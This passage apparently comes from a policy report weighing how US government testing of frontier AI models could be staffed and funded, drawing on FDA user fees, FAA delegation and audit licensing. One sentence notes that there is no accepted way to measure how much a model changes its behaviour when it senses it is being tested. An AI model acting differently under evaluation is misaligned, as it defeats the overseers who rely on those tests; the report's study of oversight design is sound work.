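GAO credited the fees with the faster approvals. Researchers at Michigan and Harvard disagreed in a 2003 study, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). The researchers also rejected the suspicion that the FDA gave larger companies special treatment in return for their money. The two findings on speed may be compatible. If extra reviewers sped up approvals, Congress could have paid for them instead, and the fees would have mattered only because it hadn't.

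Not all products were approved faster. Approval times for biological products, such as vaccines, went up and down with no clear improvement. For standard drugs with entirely new ingredients, the median rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2000 and 2001. One reason was that the FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of a final decision, which started another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% to 37% in three years. An AI evaluator with a similar target could meet it by issuing an interim report on day 28.

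The FDA added drug reviewers partly by cutting its other work. Its total staff fell slightly between 1992 and 2000, and its other work lost about 1,165 posts. To collect the fees, it had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, and it often spent more than required to be safe. Congress also left it to find about $250 million for pay rises, which it took largely from programmes without fees. As a result, it inspected fewer makers of medical devices. If developers paid CAISI to test new commercial models, its work on open-weight Chinese models, which nobody would pay for, could lose staff and money in the same way.

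### Did the fees make drugs less safe?

For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 1.56% of the drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those it approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected to this comparison because each group contained only a handful of withdrawals. The rate rose from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after, which could easily be chance. Some withdrawals also happened because doctors and patients used a drug wrongly, which a slower review might not have prevented.

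Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, argued that GAO's figures supported the consumer group Public Citizen's criticism of the user fee programme. In the group's 1998 survey, FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Reviewers and managers would sometimes disagree even without fees, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the manager was wrong.

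The deadlines are a more convincing cause for concern than the money. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. Deadlines could affect reviewers this way even if taxpayers paid the full cost. GAO also found that the workload contributed to unusually high staff turnover and left reviewers with less time for training.

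When Congress renewed the fees in 2002, it allowed the FDA to spend about $71 million of the fee money over five years on monitoring drugs after approval. Fees now cover well over half the cost of the drug review programme.

Fees could ease CAISSI's budget problem and, if Congress allowed it, fund higher pay, as they do at the bank supervisors. If fees covered half of IFP's $84 million centre and it tested 30 models a year, each test would cost a developer $1.4 million. That is less than a third of the roughly $4.7 million the FDA charged in fiscal 2026 for a new drug application with clinical data. But the FDA collects from many companies, while a few developers make most frontier models. If five developers split the $42 million equally, losing one would cut the centre's budget by a tenth. Even the FDA collected $57 million less than it expected between 1998 and 2002 because companies submitted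 fewer drugs.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

Policymakers and think tanks have proposed versions of all these arrangements for AI. The arrangements differ mainly in who employs the testers and who chooses them.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who chooses the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs as assessors | Non-profit laboratories under government contract | The Pentagon | Government |
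| Licensed verifiers | Private organisations with a federal licence | Probably the developer | Probably the developer |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |

### Government laboratories run by contractors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) check the classified standards for frontier models. It names four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved.

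This would avoid several limits. FFRDC employees aren't on the General Schedule, and the government's limit on reimbursing contractor salaries is above $600,000. The laboratories also have secure sites, and their long-term contracts let an agency assign them work without a new competition. However, Congress limits how many staff-years the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs, and frontier AI work would have to compete for them with weapons and intelligence projects. New employees would still need clearances, and the laboratories would still need access to developers' models.

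The FAA's experience gives some reason to hope that an FFRDC will criticise the agency that funds it. MITRE, which runs an FFRDC for the FAA, conducted the survey in which FAA employees complained about outside pressure, and its draft report bluntly criticised the agency's leaders. But that draft became public through a congressional investigation, and a classified assessment of an AI standard might never be made public.

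The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, which could recruit from the same pool as industry. This would suit CAISI's civilian work better than a Pentagon laboratory, but it would lack the main advantage of the existing centres, which already have buildings and cleared staff.

With either kind of FFRDC, the government would need fewer engineers of its own, but it would still need some. CMS's trouble with CGI Federal shows what can happen when nobody in the agency can write a clear description of the work or recognise a poor result. The NSA already has people who can do both for hacking tests. CAISSI would need at least one experienced person in each subject it hands over, and preferably two in case one leaves.

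### Licensed private verifiers

The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISSI out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. According to Transformer, developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan hadn't introduced the bill by July, and a clause overriding state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The two representatives were trying to pass parts of it separately.

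Private verifiers would avoid the government's pay and purchasing rules, and would need federal security approval only for work that involves government systems or secrets. A law requiring developers to have an auditor would also give every developer a reason to grant some access, which no American law does now.

The main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to please them. A verifier would still be more independent than Boeing's delegates, who worked for Boeing. But there are few frontier developers, so losing one customer could ruin a small verifier. A developer could also look for a lenient one.

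Licensing alone doesn't prevent inadequate audits. American companies that sell shares to the public must hire auditors registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Accounting has had written standards for decades, but the board still needed inspectors who could check the work to find these problems.

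CAISSI could check verifiers by repeating some of their tests. Suppose verifiers test 30 models a year and one firm does five of those tests badly. If the centre repeats each test with a probability of one in ten, it has about a 41% chance of repeating at least one of the bad ones, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. With a probability of one in three, the chance rises to about 87%, but the centre would have to run about ten full tests a year, more than one that only handles licences could manage. It would also need the same version of each model and enough skill to find what the verifier had missed.

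Licensing would therefore reduce how much testing the government has to do, but not the level of skill it needs. The draft bill's $100 million a year would pay for both. If Congress created the licensing system but funded it at H.R. 9363's $20 million, CAISSI could end up like the FAA's Boeing office, with a few engineers responsible for far more work than they can examine.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

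The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to keep developers from choosing their own auditors. It would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Since developers wouldn't award the contracts, an auditor that reported an embarrassing flaw couldn't lose its next one by annoying the developer.

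Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar pooled fund. To qualify, assessors would need strong security and a record of finding flaws in models. An independent manager could reduce the antitrust risk of competing developers pooling their money. Developers have used a similar arrangement before for the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute managed at first.

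A clearinghouse would avoid federal pay limits for the auditors and would need less money from Congress, but it couldn't force developers to take part. Developers that expect bad results have the most reason to stay out, so the public could learn little about the most worrying models. Government agencies and large customers could encourage participation by buying only models that an accredited auditor has tested.

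The clearinghouse may also have too few auditors to choose from, since the EU and the US already share some suppliers. If only three firms can run a serious hacking test and two have recent ties to the developer, the clearinghouse can assign only the third.

The Federation argues that a clearinghouse is needed partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That is a good reason to have private auditors do the testing. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so an administration that controlled its leaders could influence which auditors it accredited. The clearinghouse would also need technical staff at least as good as the auditors', because a firm's track record and description of its methods don't show whether it can get the best performance out of a new model.

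### Where the comparisons fail

Aircraft makers and drug companies can't sell a new product until a regulator approves it, which is why drug companies pay the regulator's fees. The European AI Act doesn't require approval before each release of a frontier AI model and, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, neither does the June 2026 executive order. A developer that dislikes the price or deadline of a voluntary test can therefore release its model without the test.

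The FAA and the FDA also rely on established methods. The FAA has detailed rules for large passenger aircraft, and drug companies can discuss the design of their clinical trials with the FDA in advance. A reviewer can then compare what a company did with what it should have done. AI evaluation has no agreed token budget for a hacking test and no accepted way to measure how much a model's behaviour changes in response to signs that it is being tested. A licensed verifier could therefore follow every written rule and still miss a dangerous ability.

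Aviation has new technology too, so the difference isn't complete. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias 2021) explains that the FAA can write "special conditions" when its standards don't cover a novel feature, and that it increasingly has to do so for software and automation. Delegation failed with MCAS, which was new software in an old design. Certifying new software is also the part of the FAA's work most like testing AI, which is a reason to be more careful about delegating AI tests than the agency was with aircraft.

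Government AI evaluators may also have less time than the FAA or FDA. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's certificate in 2012 and got it in 2017, and the FDA took about six months to review even a priority drug. An AI evaluator may have four weeks with a model, and the developer may release a better one a few months later. The FAA can also ground an aircraft, and the FDA can press a company to withdraw a drug. A developer can withdraw a closed model in much the same way, but not an open-weight one.
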